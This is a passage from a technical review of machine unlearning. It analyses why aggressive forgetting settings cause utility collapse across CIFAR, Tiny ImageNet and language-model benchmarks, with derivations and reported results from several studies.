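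This result suggests another reason why forgetting a random set of images endangers the retained data. The features of 5,000 randomly chosen images usually cover all 512 dimensions of the feature space, so combining them can reproduce any retained image's features exactly. By contrast, the features of 5,000 cat images cluster around one center and mostly cover the directions that distinguish cats. The proposition does not strictly apply to either example, since both have many more images than features, but the overlap between forgotten and retained features matters in the same way.

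Dolgova and Stich also show that if training on random labels continues indefinitely, with some weight decay and suitably decreasing step sizes, the expected score of every sample goes to zero, however little the sample resembles the forget set. The model then gives each class a probability of 50%, which is utility collapse in a two-class problem.

Most practical methods also train on retained data, and the third proposition covers that case. If the model trains on all retained samples alongside the random labels, and the weight decay approaches zero, it matches the retrained model on every retained training sample. It can still make errors on new samples, and the error on each one depends on the part of that sample's features that comes from the forget set.

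That protection of the training samples depends on having enough features to fit every sample separately. The model can then minimize both the retain and forget terms, so the weight between them doesn't affect the final result. A linear adapter with 512 features can't fit 45,000 retained images separately, so it has to compromise between the two losses, and β sets the balance. This is why a retain term can restore the training samples in Dolgova and Stich's model, while Almudévar and Ortega's retained training images collapsed.

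### Damage near the forget set in trained networks

Dolgova and Stich first checked the propositions on artificial data. In the gradient-ascent test, they trained on 5,000 samples with ten features and deleted one sample. In the random-label test, they trained on 15 samples with 20 features, deleted one sample, and evaluated on 10,000 new ones. In both tests, the unlearned model differed more from the retrained model on samples that were more similar to the deleted one.

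The next experiments used neural networks. Deleting the digit 9 from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reduced accuracy most on the digits whose features were closest to those of the 9s. This happened with both gradient ascent and random labels.

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 and ResNet-56, a 56-layer network. The researchers deleted half or nine tenths of the couch training images, so some couches remained for the network to recognize. The table gives accuracy on retained training images, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the network's weights would have differed without the deleted samples and adjusts the weights accordingly.

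| Couches deleted | Method | All retained images | Retained couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50% | Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% |
| 50% | Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% |
| 50% | Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| 90% | Retrained model | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 90% | Gradient ascent | 94.8% | 32.4% |
| 90% | Influence unlearning | 97.8% | 17.6% |
| 90% | Random labels | 94.3% | 68.0% |

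Most of the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. When half of the couch images were deleted, influence unlearning lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the model misclassified a quarter of the remaining couches. The 250 retained couch images are about 0.5% of the retain set, so even misclassifying all of them would barely change overall accuracy. In random-sample forgetting, every class contains both forgotten and retained images, so similar local damage could occur throughout the dataset.

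None of these networks collapsed overall. Dolgova and Stich chose settings that kept overall retain accuracy above 90% where possible, so the experiment shows which retained data moderate forgetting damages but not how that damage grows into a collapse. A separate test supports the idea that the damage begins with retained data similar to the forget set. When they took a single gradient-ascent step on the forget set, accuracy fell most on the retained images that most resembled the forgotten couches.

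The evidence is less clear for random labels than for gradient ascent. Further training on retained images alone, with no forget term, also reduced overall retain accuracy, to 94.1%, so the random labels probably did not cause most of the overall loss in that row of the table. Their effect is easier to see on the retained couches, where accuracy was 95.2% after the further training alone and 88.2% with random labels.

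Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to what they call target mismatch, in which random labels train the model toward predictions that the retrained model would not make. To correct this, they trained a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted couches and used its predictions as labels for the forget set. With half of the couches deleted, accuracy was 99.4% on all retained images and 97.4% on the retained couches, much closer to the retrained model's accuracy.

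Better labels can't be the whole reason for that improvement. When the small network learned from randomly chosen retained images, it classified almost none of the deleted couches correctly, but its accuracy on the retained couches was still 97.6%. The new method also used a different optimizer and learning rate from the random-label method, which may account for part of the gain. The choice of images did seem to matter for new couches, where test accuracy was 43.0% with similar images and 37.6% with random ones, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. This matches the third proposition, in which training on the retain set repairs the retained samples but not new ones, although the 5-point difference is within the variation between runs.

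### Overlap between the forget set and the retain set

A strong forget term does the most harm when forgotten and retained images overlap in feature space. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) explain in *CoUn* that forgetting a class is easier than forgetting random images because there is less overlap. In their CIFAR-10 example, a model retrained without any trucks labeled 69% of them as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. A model retrained without a random 10% of all images still labeled 97.42% of the forgotten trucks correctly.

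After random-sample forgetting, a forgotten truck therefore nearly always belongs among the other trucks. A loss that pulls it toward the mean or gives it a random label works against the result that unlearning should reproduce. In class forgetting, the truck has to leave its old cluster anyway, and few retained images are there to be damaged. However, Khalil and colleagues' figures are not a direct test of which task is harder. In both cases, further training on the retain set alone brought the predictions for forgotten trucks within one percentage point of the retrained model's, on average.

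The argument about overlap goes back to Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), who measure it with an "entanglement score":

score = (spread of retained features + spread of forgotten features) / (½ (‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²))

Here μ_R and μ_F are the mean features of the retain set and the forget set, and each set's spread is the average squared distance of its features from their mean. The score is high when the two means nearly coincide. If ten classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters, forgetting one whole class gives a score of about 2. A random draw of 3,000 images from 45,000 gives a score of about 13,000, because its mean is almost the same as the full dataset's.

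To test the effect of overlap, Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, with average overlap scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They rated each unlearned model from 0 to 1 by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained model's on forgotten, retained and test images. The rating for unlearning with random labels fell from 0.77 on the set with the least overlap to 0.44 on the set with the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label on a forgotten image also changes the labels the model gives to its retained neighbors. Dolgova and Stich later derived this effect for a simple model.

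The test does not fully isolate the effect of overlap. The original model's score also fell from 0.94 to 0.76 without any unlearning, so part of the decline reflects a greater difference between the original and retrained models. The high-overlap set also contained more memorized images, which a model classifies correctly mainly because it trained on them. Zhao and colleagues found that these images are harder for most methods to unlearn. But random labels worked better on memorized images, so memorization is unlikely to explain why that method did so badly at high overlap.

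Even the most entangled of the three sets scored far below a random draw. Zhao and colleagues got forget sets with scores closer to a random draw's, between about 15,000 and 33,000, when they selected images by how strongly the network had memorized them, regardless of their position in feature space. For the least memorized images, leaving the original model unchanged already worked well, because the retrained model recognized them too. Random labeling did badly on the same images, pushing accuracy on the forget set well below the retrained model's.

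## Why does the limit appear to be lower on harder datasets?

According to Almudévar and Ortega, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet starts to collapse at β = 0.01, a lower threshold than on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was near chance at 0.1. The best explanation is that when the adapter shrinks all features toward their mean, an image's predicted label changes sooner if that class scores only slightly higher than the others. Harder datasets tend to have smaller gaps between scores and more competing classes. The sweep can't confirm this explanation because the three datasets differ in too many other ways, and in another of their experiments, CIFAR-10 was the most fragile of the three.

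### How far features can shrink before a label changes

In random-sample forgetting, the best unrestricted adapter leaves every image at 1/(1 + β) of its old distance from the mean μ. The final layer then gives each class c the score w_c · z + b_c, where z is the image's features, w_c the class's weights and b_c its bias, a constant. Take an image of class y and one rival class c, and define:

m = (w_y − w_c) · (z − μ)

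o = (w_c · μ + b_c) − (w_y · μ + b_y)

The number o is the rival's head start, or how far it leads the true class at the mean point, where an image has no distinguishing features. The number m is how much the image's own features favor the true class. Before unlearning, the true class leads by m − o. Shrinking the features reduces m but not o, so the true class stays ahead of the rival only while

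m / (1 + β) > o

If o is zero or negative, a correctly labeled image passes this test at any finite β. If o is positive, the image has a limit:

β < m/o − 1

This condition is not in Almudévar and Ortega's paper, but it follows from their two losses. In an invented example, an image with m = 10 and o = 1 keeps its label up to β = 9, while an image with m = 4 and o = 1.5 keeps it only up to about β = 1.7. The second image's limit is about five times lower because it starts with a smaller lead (2.5 instead of 9) and its o is larger.

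Only the ratio of m to o matters. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles both and leaves the limit unchanged, so larger scores alone do not make a network safer.

Both predicted limits are far above 0.1, the highest value in the sweep, so shrinkage alone again predicts too little damage. For the linear adapter to lose more than half of the retained Tiny ImageNet images at β = 0.01, the typical image's lead would have to be less than 1% of its rival's head start, which is implausibly small. The condition can therefore explain why one dataset has a lower limit than another, but not why the observed limits are so low.

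If the code averages the retain loss over 512 features, as suggested earlier, a β of 0.01 acts like a β of about 5, and 0.1 acts like about 51. The image with a limit of 1.7 would then lose its label at a β of 0.01, and the image with a limit of 9 would lose it at 0.1. This resembles the difference between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but it is not evidence, because the values of m and o are made up.

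### More classes and smaller leads

An image keeps its label only if its true class scores higher than every other class, so its limit is the lowest of the limits set by each of the other classes. There are 9 other classes in CIFAR-10, 99 in CIFAR-100 and 199 in Tiny ImageNet. If each had an independent 1% chance of outscoring the true class at some β, the image would have a 9% chance of losing its label on CIFAR-10, 63% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on Tiny ImageNet.

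In practice, rival classes are not independent, since an image that resembles a wolf probably also resembles a husky. Also, only rivals with a positive head start pose a risk. The number of such rivals ranges from zero for the class with the highest score at μ to C − 1 for the class with the lowest. The average is (C − 1)/2, or 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 99.5 on Tiny ImageNet, so it still grows with the number of classes.

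A network with enough features can keep 200 classes almost as far apart as ten. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network can space its classes equally as long as their number is at most one more than the number of features. Beyond that point, some classes must be closer than others, and similar ones such as cats and dogs tend to be neighbors. ResNet-34 has 512 features, more than enough to space the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet equally. If class centers are equally spaced and stay the same distance from their mean, any two are only about 5% closer with 200 classes than with ten.

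Any serious crowding must therefore come from the images or the training. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) compares two residual networks with the same architecture and hyperparameters, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. They reached 61% and 44% test accuracy, respectively. Margins, the distances between images' features and the nearest class boundary, were generally larger on CIFAR-10 after adjustment for scale. This supports the idea that leads are smaller on harder datasets, but the evidence comes from only one pair of rather inaccurate networks. Margins also don't measure how much of a lead would survive shrinkage, which depends on the scores at μ.

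### Neural collapse and the scores at the mean

Those scores depend partly on neural collapse, the pattern that the zero-shot method relies on. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), who described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide it into four properties:

- NC1: the features of each class converge to their class mean.
- NC2: the class means become equally long and equally spaced, measured from the overall mean.
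- NC3: the final layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- NC4: the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

For a fully collapsed network with C classes of equal size, they derive the best final layer under a squared-error loss. That layer gives every class the same score, 1/C, when its input is the overall feature mean. Since no class starts with a higher score, shrinkage doesn't change the predicted labels.

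Image classifiers usually train with a different loss, cross-entropy, but Jiang and colleagues note that the biases also compensate for the mean of the features under that loss. Shrinkage should therefore do the most damage in networks that are far from full collapse.

Almudévar and Ortega measured three of the properties in their networks before unlearning. A lower NC1 and a higher NC3 or NC4 indicate stronger collapse.

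| Dataset | NC1: spread within classes relative to spread between them | NC3: alignment of weights and class means | NC4: agreement with the nearest-center rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.9996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.08 | 0.75 | 0.9908 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.86 | 0.70 | 0.9355 |

All three measures rank the datasets in an order consistent with the explanation. The nearest-center rule also lowers training accuracy by 6.4 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.04 points on CIFAR-10. Some Tiny ImageNet images therefore lie closer to another class's center than to their own, and these probably have small leads. But they are a small minority, whereas the linear adapter lost more than half of the retained images at β = 0.01.

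The 37-fold rise in NC1 looks more dramatic than it is. Papyan and colleagues compute NC1 as

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W describes the spread of features within classes, Σ_B describes the spread of the class means, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks a kind of inverse that ignores directions in which the class means do not vary. Suppose the class means are equally spaced at a distance r from the overall mean, and the features of every class have the same variance s² in every direction. The formula then becomes

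NC1 = ((C − 1)² / C) · (s² / r²)

With s and r unchanged, going from 10 to 200 classes raises NC1 about 24-fold, even though any two classes overlap almost as little as before. If Almudévar and Ortega used this formula, dividing out the effect of C leaves 0.026 for CIFAR-10, 0.021 for CIFAR-100 and 0.040 for Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 would then be slightly more collapsed than CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet only moderately less collapsed. These figures are rough because real features do not spread equally in all directions, but they show how much of the trend the number of classes alone could produce.

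In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) found another weakness in NC1. It divides by the spread of the class means in each direction, so a few directions in which the means barely differ can make NC1 very large. In a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the smallest of these spreads was about 0.002. Their own index avoids dividing by such small numbers, but in the equal-spacing example it also rises with the number of classes.

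There is independent evidence that large, difficult datasets stay further from full neural collapse. On ImageNet, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a spread within classes that averages about 33% of the length of the class mean. The final layer's weight vectors are also unequally spaced, with "easy" classes further from the others. This makes unequal leads likely. But none of these measurements gives the scores at μ, so the link between weak neural collapse and a low limit on β remains an inference.

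### Other differences between the datasets

"Complexity" is not a single property that Almudévar and Ortega varied. The three experiments differ in at least the following ways:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Total training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-34 |
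| Passes over the data when retraining | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Images forgotten at random | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Every row changes between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images are also larger, 64 pixels wide instead of 32. Its lower limit could come from the number of classes, the smaller number of examples per class, the network, the training or the images themselves. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* likewise attributes the difficulty of a classification problem to the number of classes, the sample size and the complexity of the visual concepts.

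The same factors affect neural collapse, so the diagnostics do not separate them. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that a trained network's distance from exact collapse depends on the dataset, architecture and hyperparameters. Papyan and colleagues chose a different network depth for each dataset to suit its difficulty.

Using the same network for all three datasets would remove an obvious difference but not make the conditions identical. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks needed only their shallower layers for simple datasets but all of their layers for difficult ones. A ResNet-18 may therefore need all its layers for Tiny ImageNet but fewer for CIFAR-10, where the extra layers can pull each class closer together.

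Greater overlap between the forget set and the retain set is a less promising explanation, because a randomly drawn forget set overlaps almost completely with the retain set on any dataset. When the forget set is random, the distance between the two sets' means in Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score is proportional to the spread of the features. The spread therefore cancels out, and the expected score depends almost entirely on the number of images.

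Removing 5,000 of 50,000 images gives a score of about 22,000 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the score doesn't reflect the difference in difficulty between them. Removing 10,000 of 100,000 images from Tiny ImageNet gives about 44,000 only because the sets are twice as large, not because the images are harder.

### A test in which CIFAR-10 was the most fragile

Almudévar and Ortega perturbed the zero-shot method's stand-ins for the class centers with noise, and the results were the reverse of the expected order. The table gives accuracy on retained training images after random-sample forgetting, averaged over five runs.

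| Noise level | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.2 | 48.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.3 | 38.3% | 89.6% | 78.8% |

CIFAR-10, supposedly the easy dataset, lost about 60 points at the highest noise level, three times as many as Tiny ImageNet. The standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 was 7.1 points, far too small to account for the difference. Class forgetting showed the same pattern in a milder form, with test accuracy on the retained classes falling by 21.7 points on CIFAR-10, 10.7 on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

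This is a counterexample to the claim that unlearning is always more fragile on complex datasets. It does not refute the margin condition, which concerns a pull toward the mean, because the damage here came from protecting the wrong points in feature space while the forgetting weight stayed the same.

Strong neural collapse may make this kind of damage worse. If all the retained cat images have nearly the same features, an adapter that moves those features across a class boundary mislabels about 4,500 images at once. Losing one class lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with half a point on Tiny ImageNet. This would help explain why the standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 was about ten times that on the other datasets.

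The noise test is also confounded, because it uses the same three networks as the sweep. It applies the same noise levels to every dataset, regardless of the length of the weight vectors. At a level of 0.3, the noise added to a vector with 512 entries has a typical length of about 6.8, which would overwhelm a weight vector of length 2 but affect one of length 20 much less. If CIFAR-10's weight vectors were the shortest, its classes would have received the most noise relative to vector length.

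### How to separate the causes

The most direct experiment would vary the number of classes within one dataset and one architecture. Researchers could train a ResNet-18 on 10, 50, 100 and 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with 500 images per class, then unlearn a random 10% of the images each time. They would need several groups of ten classes, since ten dog breeds are harder to tell apart than ten unrelated objects. They would also need smaller steps in β than the sweep's factor of ten. Five values per factor of ten would locate each limit to within a factor of about 1.6.

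Adding classes in this way also adds images. Researchers could instead keep the images the same and change only the labels. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups, and *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes unlearning with a model trained on those 20 labels. Comparing it with a model trained on all 100 would show whether finer labels lower the limit on the same images. The broader groups contain more varied images and five times as many examples per label, so this comparison works best alongside the one that adds classes. Cutting CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class would test the effect of sample size without changing the number of classes.

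Other unlearning studies use designs that could isolate the effect of the network. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and removes 1%, 10% or 50% of the data at random. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a ResNet-18 on all three datasets, and adds a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. It tunes the unlearning settings separately for each combination, but a test of β would have to keep the other settings fixed.

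The margin condition can be tested without training new networks. Using Almudévar and Ortega's original models, researchers could calculate m and o for every retained image and every rival class, take the lowest limit for each image, and count how many images should keep their labels at each β. If the predicted accuracies fell in the right order across datasets, but at values of β that were too high by the same factor on each, the explanation would still hold and the scaling of the losses would probably account for the error. If the predicted limits were the same for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the cause would have to be something other than shrinkage.

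## Do other unlearning methods fail in the same way?

Other unlearning methods can also damage a network when they are set to forget too aggressively, though in different ways. Some networks fall to chance level, others seem to lose only what they had memorized about individual training images, and some language models refuse questions they could still answer. The setting responsible can be a weight in the loss, a threshold, an amount of noise or a number of training steps.

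### Eight other methods at one setting each

Almudévar and Ortega compared their adapter with the eight approximate methods below. The table gives accuracy on the retained training images after forgetting a random 10% of the data, averaged over five runs. The last three methods work without the retained images.

| Method | How it forgets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
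| Adapter, standard setting, β = 0.001 | Pulls features toward the mean | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | Moves predictions on the forget set away from the original network's | 99.9% | 100.0% | 54.5% |
| Bad Teacher | Copies an untrained network's predictions on the forget set | 88.7% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| Langevin Unlearning | Adds noise to the training steps | 97.9% | 31.3% | 14.8% |
| AMUN | Trains on altered forget images that fool the network | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
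| NatMU | Blends retained images into the forget images | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Boundary Shrinking | Moves forgotten images into a neighboring class | 95.5% | 29.9% | 55.0% |
| EMMN | Trains on artificial images made from noise | 15.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GKT | Trains a new network on generated images | 41.3% | 56.0% | 63.3% |

Almudévar and Ortega chose one configuration of each rival method per dataset rather than reporting a sweep, and they list no settings for Langevin Unlearning, AMUN or NatMU. A low score may therefore reflect poor tuning. The scores also don't always fall as the datasets get harder. Bad Teacher and Boundary Shrinking had their lowest scores on CIFAR-100, and GKT had its highest on Tiny ImageNet.

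SCRUB, a method from 2023, alternates between "max steps", which push predictions on the forget set away from the original network's, and "min steps", which restore predictions on the retain set. It has no single forgetting weight, but more max steps mean stronger forgetting. Two weights, α and γ, multiply the terms that protect retained data, so raising them favors retention over forgetting. With the same α and γ, Almudévar and Ortega used one max step and 15 min steps on Tiny ImageNet, and five max steps and four min steps on CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet had the lowest accuracy of the datasets, despite having the fewest max steps and the most min steps.

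On Tiny ImageNet, SCRUB seems to have erased what the network had memorized about the whole training set while leaving most of its general ability intact, although the result has been described as a collapse. Its accuracy on training images was 54.5%, close to the original network's 59.7% on test images, so SCRUB's network handled its own training images much as if they were new. Its predictions on test images also stayed fairly close to the retrained model's. The cross-entropy between the two was 1.25, the same as for AMUN, and only the adapter's was lower, at 1.13.

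Langevin Unlearning did more serious damage. Its cross-entropy on Tiny ImageNet was 3.92, so its predictions on new images had also moved far from the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was lower after class forgetting (62.0% on test images) than after random-sample forgetting (97.9% on training images), the opposite of the adapter's pattern. The strength of the method's forgetting depends on the amount of noise, so without the noise levels we can't tell whether class forgetting was harder or just used more noise.

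EMMN is the clearest case of utility collapse, with accuracy near chance on all three datasets. Its strength depends on the learning rate of its "impair" steps, which was 0.01 on every dataset, and on the number of steps, which was always two. The network became confidently wrong. Its cross-entropy on Tiny ImageNet was 19.01, whereas giving all 200 classes equal probability would give about 5.3. Shrinking features toward their mean should instead make a network less confident. EMMN trains without real retained images, so poor substitutes for them may have caused the collapse, as they did when Almudévar and Ortega added noise to their own zero-shot method.

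With GKT, collapse can also depend on chance. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 averages 56.0%, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Five runs would give those figures if three kept about 93% accuracy and two fell to about 1%.

AMUN and NatMU kept more than 99% accuracy on every dataset, but partly because they forgot little. On Tiny ImageNet, a membership inference attack scored 80.5% against AMUN and 78.6% against NatMU, close to the 79.2% it scored against the original network and above the 73.0% it scored against the retrained model.

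### Two older methods: a forgetting weight and a weight penalty

An early study already reported a limit on the forgetting weight. Chen, Wang and Huang (2021), in *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network*, removed a random 1% of the training data. They first trained a reference network on a tenth of the data, excluding the forget set. They then adjusted the original network until its predictions on the forget set matched the reference network's, using the loss

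λ · (divergence from the reference on forgotten images) + (1 − λ) · (training loss on retained images)

On MNIST, accuracy clearly dropped at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 but stayed steady at 0.01 and below. In terms of β, the drop appeared between about 0.01 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which left accuracy at 98.12%, compared with 98.97% before unlearning. A higher λ did not improve forgetting, which they measured by planting a hidden trigger in the forget set and checking whether the network still responded to it.

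The paper is weak evidence that harder datasets need a lower weight, because its text recommends λ = 0.001 for CIFAR-10 but its table of settings lists 0.01. The forgetting term has a fairly harmless target, since the reference network classified 87% of MNIST test images correctly. A network that matched it exactly would lose accuracy but stay far above chance.

ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a weight penalty and has no forget term. They searched values of the penalty's strength, γ, from 0.00001 to 0.1 and settled on about 0.0005. In ordinary gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount at each step, the learning rate times γ. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would reduce a weight of 0.05 to zero in 10,000 steps at γ = 0.0005, but in only 50 steps at γ = 0.1, unless the retain loss counteracted the shrinkage. Because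 the penalty does not distinguish between retained and forgotten images, the method relies on further training on the retain set to restore the weights that retained images depend on.

At the chosen value, the penalty did little damage. Accuracy on retained training images was 96.51% with a constant γ and 96.61% after the same kind of training with no penalty. Test accuracy was about three points lower with the penalty, unless γ decreased during training. Jia and colleagues don't report accuracy at γ = 0.1, so their results show a modest loss of accuracy at a sensible setting but not the value at which accuracy collapses.

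Their comparison of other methods also shows that random-sample forgetting isn't always more damaging than class forgetting. Both kinds of forgetting removed 10% of CIFAR-10 from the same type of network. Fisher forgetting kept 99.45% accuracy on retained training images after class forgetting but 92.05% after random-sample forgetting. For gradient ascent, the figures were 92.60% and 93.31%, so the type of forget set made almost no difference.

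### Dampening methods and their threshold

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks selected weights without further training. It first estimates how important each weight is to a set of images by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over them. If a weight's importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the full training set, SSD shrinks that weight. A smaller α selects more weights, so the risk of utility collapse increases as α decreases.

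*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tested SSD on class forgetting with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with its 20 broader labels. For each result, the table adds the differences in test accuracy from the retrained model on retained and forgotten classes, so zero is a perfect match. All these runs computed importance in batches of 256 images.

| α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
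|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.06 | 12.05 | 75.42 |
| 4 | 20.66 | 3.62 | 67.60 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 33.43 |
| 10 | 93.49 | 0.45 | 24.32 |
| 12 | 93.73 | 0.32 | 18.74 |
| 20 | 93.71 | 88.79 | 8.09 |
| 50 | 93.72 | 89.50 | 0.75 |

Each dataset has a usable range of α. SSD damages the retained classes if α is too low and leaves the network almost unchanged if it is too high. On CIFAR-10, SSD worked almost perfectly at α = 8 but forgot practically nothing at α = 10, judging by comparison with the original network's distance of 93.72.

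When Muizz and colleagues also varied the batch size, the best α rose from 8 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. This looks like further evidence that harder datasets need gentler settings, but the size of the forget set offers a simpler explanation. Let s be the forget set's share of the training data. A weight's importance to the full training set is then

s · (importance to the forget set) + (1 − s) · (importance to the retain set)

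Importance is never negative, so this sum is at least s times the importance to the forget set. The ratio that SSD compares with α therefore can't exceed 1/s. One class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, 5% of CIFAR-20 and 1% of CIFAR-100, so the upper limits are 10, 20 and 100. If α is above the limit, SSD selects no weights.

This derivation is not in the paper, and it is only approximate here because Muizz and colleagues average gradients within batches before squaring them. Still, it predicts where SSD stopped working on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20. The rise from 8 to 50 may therefore reflect the size of the forget set more than the difficulty of the images.

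The ceiling also helps explain why SSD can destroy a network when few forget images are available. With five images out of 50,000, the ceiling is 10,000 instead of 10 and the importance estimate is noisy, so a threshold of 8 can select far more weights. Muizz and colleagues kept the α that worked for a whole class and gave SSD fewer images of that class. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy on the retained classes fell by up to 85.34 points, to about chance level. A variant that needs no labels lost up to 86.09 points. For some other classes, SSD barely changed the network. Choosing a new α for each number of images didn't solve the problem, since the distance with five CIFAR-10 images was still 87.5 points.

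These experiments cover only class forgetting. In random-sample forgetting, a weight should be about as important to the forget set as to the full training set, so most ratios should be close to 1. An α of 8 would probably select almost no weights, and an α near 1 would select them largely by chance.

UnAct, Muizz and colleagues' own method, avoids the changing ceiling. In each round, it ranks the network's late units by how strongly they respond to the forget images and weakens a fixed share from the top, so the size of the edit doesn't depend on how many images are available. Across 125 runs with different classes and numbers of images, retain accuracy on test images was never more than 2.45 points below the retrained model's.

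The share of units that UnAct weakens can still be too large. When it weakened half of the units in each of 20 rounds, its distance from the retrained model was 7.2 points on CIFAR-10, 77.7 on CIFAR-20 and 75.0 on CIFAR-100. The retrained models scored 85.7% and 77.7% on the retained classes of the two harder datasets, so the unlearned models had probably lost almost all of that accuracy. This is better evidence than the SSD thresholds that the limit is lower on harder datasets, because the network architecture and the share of units were the same. It is not conclusive, because the weakening factor also differed between datasets.

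### Forgetting losses with and without a lower bound

Gradient ascent can diverge because its forget loss has no minimum. The loss on a forgotten image is log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Reducing p from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers this loss by another 6.9, even though the network was already wrong. Guessing among ten classes gives a retain loss of only 2.3. If the two terms have equal weight, the optimizer can therefore lower the total loss by ruining retained predictions to make forgotten ones slightly more wrong.

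The forgetting gradient grows as unlearning proceeds. Its magnitude with respect to the correct label's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. This is close to zero while the network is confident in the correct label and approaches one as the network becomes wrong. Only the retain term, the learning rate or early stopping limits the damage.

A simplified case shows how abrupt the failure can be. Suppose the network can't tell forgotten images from retained ones, so that both sets have the same average training loss, ℓ. The total for gradient ascent is then

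ℓ − βℓ = (1 − β)ℓ

When β is below 1, the best network is still the one with the lowest training loss, but above 1 the sign reverses and larger errors on every image lower the loss without limit.

A bounded objective can behave more gradually. One example penalizes the divergence of the network's predictions from equal probabilities for all classes, which can't fall below zero. Under the same assumption, the best probability p for the correct class satisfies

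β p · ln(p/q) = 1

where q is the probability of each other class. At any finite β, p is larger than q, so the correct label stays ahead. With ten classes, p is about 48% at β = 1 and 17% at β = 10, where each wrong class has about 9%. The network becomes much less confident but still picks the right label.

A real network may not reach that ideal solution. Almudévar and Ortega's forget loss also has a minimum, yet their adapter fell almost to chance at β = 0.1. A lower bound stops the loss from falling without limit, but it does not ensure that training produces a useful network.

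### Language models

Experiments with language models show the same distinction. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 and a benchmark of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. They trained the model to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of this data while continuing to train it on retained answers. Their utility score runs from 0 to 1 and is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a single measure near zero brings the whole score close to zero.

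| Forget objective | Lower bound? | Utility, 1% removed | Utility, 5% removed | Utility, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Negative preference optimization | Yes | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Equal probability for every next word piece | Yes | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Replying "I don't know" | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Negative preference optimization resembles gradient ascent, but its updates shrink as the answer to be forgotten becomes less likely. Its score stayed above zero, but the equal-probability objective did best. The "I don't know" objective also has a lower bound, yet it failed badly on the two larger forget sets.

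The two zeros in the 5% column come from different failures. After gradient ascent, the average probability of each word piece in the correct retained answers was 0.0004. After training on refusals, it was still 0.74, so the model had kept much of its knowledge, but it almost always refused to answer.

The equal-probability method, which Yuan and colleagues call ME+GD, was not very sensitive to its forgetting weight. Forgetting improved until the weight reached about 0.1 and then leveled off. Utility hardly changed over the tested range, apart from a slight drop at high weights when they removed 1% of the data.

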